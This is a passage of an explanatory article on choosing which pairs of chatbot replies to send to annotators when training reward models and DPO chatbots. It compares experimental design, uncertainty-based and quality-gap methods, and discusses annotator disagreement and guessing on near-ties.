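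The program fixes the probabilities before anyone answers, so the design is not adaptive. Because $p(1-p)$ depends on the unknown weights, the researchers replace it with a lower bound. They also tried a more adaptive version and saw no benefit for pairs.

The experiments tested Dope on two collections of questions with chatbot answers, using 2,000 questions from each. On the Anthropic collection, which has two answers per question, Dope needed 300 comparisons to rank answers as accurately as its closest competitors, including random selection, did with 1,000. On the Nectar collection, which has five answers per question, it needed 150 rankings to match what an adaptive method called APO achieved with 500. The experiments simulated the rankings from a formula fitted to the real data, so Dope's model of how people choose was exactly right. The threefold saving may therefore be optimistic for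 real annotators.

Annotators could also rank lists drawn from a large pool of answers, but 100 answers make 3.9 million possible lists of four. *Comparing Few to Rank Many* (Thekumparampil, Hiranandani and colleagues, 2024) made choosing among them manageable by searching only a random sample of the lists at each step.

### When the winner is already clear

D-optimal design chooses comparisons to reduce uncertainty about all the weights, even when the remaining uncertainty no longer affects which reply wins. Suppose the estimated difference in scores is 3 ± 2 for one pair of replies and 0.2 ± 0.5 for another. The first estimate is less precise, but the first pair's winner is clear. Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, therefore subtract the size of the estimated difference from the margin of error and ask about the pair with the highest result. Here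 the results are −1 for the first pair and 0.3 for the second, so they would ask about the second.

In theory, Zhao and Jun's rule can need far fewer answers than a method based only on uncertainty. If each pair tests a separate feature and one of the $m$ features has a much smaller weight, $\epsilon$, than the rest, the uncertainty method needs on the order of $m/\epsilon^2$ answers to find the winner of every pair, while Zhao and Jun's rule needs on the order of $m+1/\epsilon^2$. With 36 features and $\epsilon=0.1$, that is 3,600 answers compared with 136, ignoring constants and logarithms.

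On real human labels from the Anthropic data, reward models trained on comparisons chosen by the rule predicted held-out choices more accurately than models trained on comparisons chosen at random or by four other methods. D-optimal design did well early on and then stalled, while choosing the pairs estimated to be closest to a tie started slowly and caught up. When the reward models were used to pick the best of eight replies to each prompt, the results favored the rule over every alternative, although some differences were within the margin of error.

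### Mixed results for direct preference optimization

A better reward model doesn't necessarily lead to a better chatbot. Zhao and Jun don't establish that link, but researchers working on DPO can measure the chatbot's quality directly.

In *ActiveDPO*, Lin, Verma and colleagues (2025) trained language models with two to seven billion parameters to summarize posts and answer questions. In each round, their program picked 50 pairs of replies from 3,000, favoring those that would change the model's weights in directions earlier pairs had not covered. With the same number of labels, these models scored higher than models trained on randomly chosen pairs. However, a reward model both supplied the labels and graded the results, so the test doesn't show whether people would prefer the replies.

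An older active method did worse than random selection on one model, Llama-2. Lin and colleagues also expect the choice of method to matter less with very noisy data or larger models. They found that the best data depend on the model being trained. Of three sets of comparisons, one was the best for one version of a model and the worst for another. Labels a developer chose for this year's chatbot may therefore work less well for next year's.

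*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found almost no benefit from active selection. Its method, which resembles the older one that failed on Llama-2, picks the prompts for which the model is least sure what to write, and then the pairs with the largest estimated difference in score. The researchers tested it on four models with up to seven billion parameters, using other AI models as judges. It didn't consistently improve on random selection, and each training cycle took about 20 times as long.

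The method did help with one fragile model, Gemma-2B. When Oh and colleagues trained it to be harmless using random pairs, its accuracy on general benchmarks fell by an average of 10 to 12 percentage points with two of the judges, because some runs collapsed. With active selection, its accuracy barely changed. They tested only one active selection method, so their result doesn't rule out gains from others.

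### Good measurements and good examples

In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) found large savings by choosing pairs whose winner should be easy to see. They generated replies with 30 language models, had another language model judge the chosen pairs, and trained the same eight-billion-parameter model on each set of labels. The table shows the gain in benchmark score from this training. Melikidze and colleagues count a difference as significant if it is at least 0.008 for the chatbot or 0.02 for the reward model.

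| How the program chose each pair | Chatbot trained with DPO | Reward model |
|---|---|---|
| At random | +0.046 | +0.278 |
| Most uncertain outcome | +0.016 | +0.297 |
| Two replies that both seem good | +0.023 | +0.224 |
| One reply that seems good and one that seems bad | +0.127 | +0.312 |
| Largest plausible difference in quality | +0.120 | +0.339 |

Choosing the most uncertain pairs produced a worse chatbot than random selection did, and made no significant difference to the reward model. Each of the two methods in the bottom rows produced a better chatbot with 5,000 to 10,000 comparisons than random selection did with 60,000. Reward models needed more, about 40,000 comparisons, to match the full random set. About two-thirds of the last row's chatbot advantage over random selection came from a single benchmark, AlpacaEval 2, and the chatbot was no better at following instructions.

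These results are compatible with the $p(1-p)$ calculation, which measures what a developer learns about the annotators. In DPO, each pair is also an example of what to write and what to avoid, and a clear example can improve the chatbot even if the developer could have predicted the label. *Action*, a chapter of a Stanford textbook, similarly distinguishes reducing uncertainty about preferences from acting well despite it. Oh and colleagues also chose pairs with large estimated differences but gained little. One possible reason is that all their replies to a prompt came from the same model, so they differed less in quality than replies from 30 models.

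In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind report the largest reduction in comparisons. Their nine-billion-parameter model used fewer than 20,000 comparisons to match standard RLHF with 200,000. A larger AI model, trained on real human feedback, simulated the annotators.

Choosing the pairs accounts for only part of that tenfold saving. Asghari and colleagues also updated the reward model and chatbot after every 64 comparisons, whereas the standard RLHF version collected all its comparisons first. A version with the same frequent updates but random pairs also did much better than standard RLHF. Their projected thousandfold saving with a million comparisons is extrapolated from curves fitted to much smaller experiments.

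### Many annotators, one set of weights

In a psychology experiment, the weights describe one person, but a reward model has one set of weights for all annotators and treats disagreement between them as response noise. Suppose half of the annotators prefer a frank reply nine times in ten and the other half prefer a gentle one nine times in ten. The combined answers split 50–50, and $p(1-p)$ is 0.25, as if everyone were undecided. A design method may then use much of the annotation budget on this pair and others like it, although more answers would only confirm the tie. To discover the two groups, the developer would have to record who gave each answer and ask each person about several such pairs.

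Zhao and Jun mention earlier work that allows for differences in annotators' expertise. This would help if some annotators are careless, but someone with unusual values could look like someone with little expertise.

A reward model's weights also have no psychological meaning. In the Anthropic test, Mukherjee and colleagues converted each question and answer into 768 numbers, randomly compressed these to six, and multiplied the two sets together to get 36 features. None of these features stands for honesty or tact, so nobody can judge whether an estimated weight is plausible. A method that selects comparisons to cover every direction in the feature space may also use questions on differences unrelated to values. Lin and colleagues had to correct their method because a reply's length affected its chance of selection.

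Annotation also takes time, so developers usually send out questions in batches instead of waiting for each answer. If a program picks the 50 highest-scoring pairs, many of them may be near-copies of each other. D-optimal design largely solves this problem because the program can update the information matrix as soon as it picks a pair, without knowing the answer. In the earlier example, the first tact pair adds 0.22, while a second in the same batch would add 0.18 and a third 0.15. Lin and colleagues update their selection rule within each batch in a similar way.

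### Pairs that are hard to judge

Near-ties are informative under the logistic formula only if annotators still weigh the two replies carefully. Suppose that some of them give up on a 50–50 pair and pick at random. If a share $g$ of the answers are guesses, the information falls to

$$0.25\,(1-g)^2.$$

When 40% of answers are guesses, this is 0.09, no more than a 90–10 pair provides if everyone judges it carefully. With more guessing than that, the easier pair is the better question, and it probably takes less time to answer.

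None of these studies measured how often human annotators guess or make mistakes on near-ties. Most used AI judges or simulated answers, and Zhao and Jun's human data have only one fixed label per pair. Melikidze and colleagues argue that pairs with large differences in quality give a less noisy signal, but their judge was a language model. The closest human evidence is from the kidney experiments, where people were less consistent on contested pairs than on easy ones, but judging two long chatbot replies is a different task.

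A developer can avoid some of this difficulty by looking for pairs on which the model is uncertain but people probably aren't. Suppose the developer trains many versions of a reward model, and for one pair, half of them give the first reply a 95% chance of winning and the other half give it 5%. The average prediction is 50%, as it would be for a true tie, but an answer would provide 0.71 bits of information about which versions are right.

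Asghari and colleagues used this idea, choosing the pair on which the predictions of 100 versions varied most. For a prompt that asked whether a comment was positive or negative, the predictions varied least on "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", which are two wordings of the same answer. They varied most on "positive" and "Neutral.", which are different answers, so a person who has read the comment can probably choose between them.
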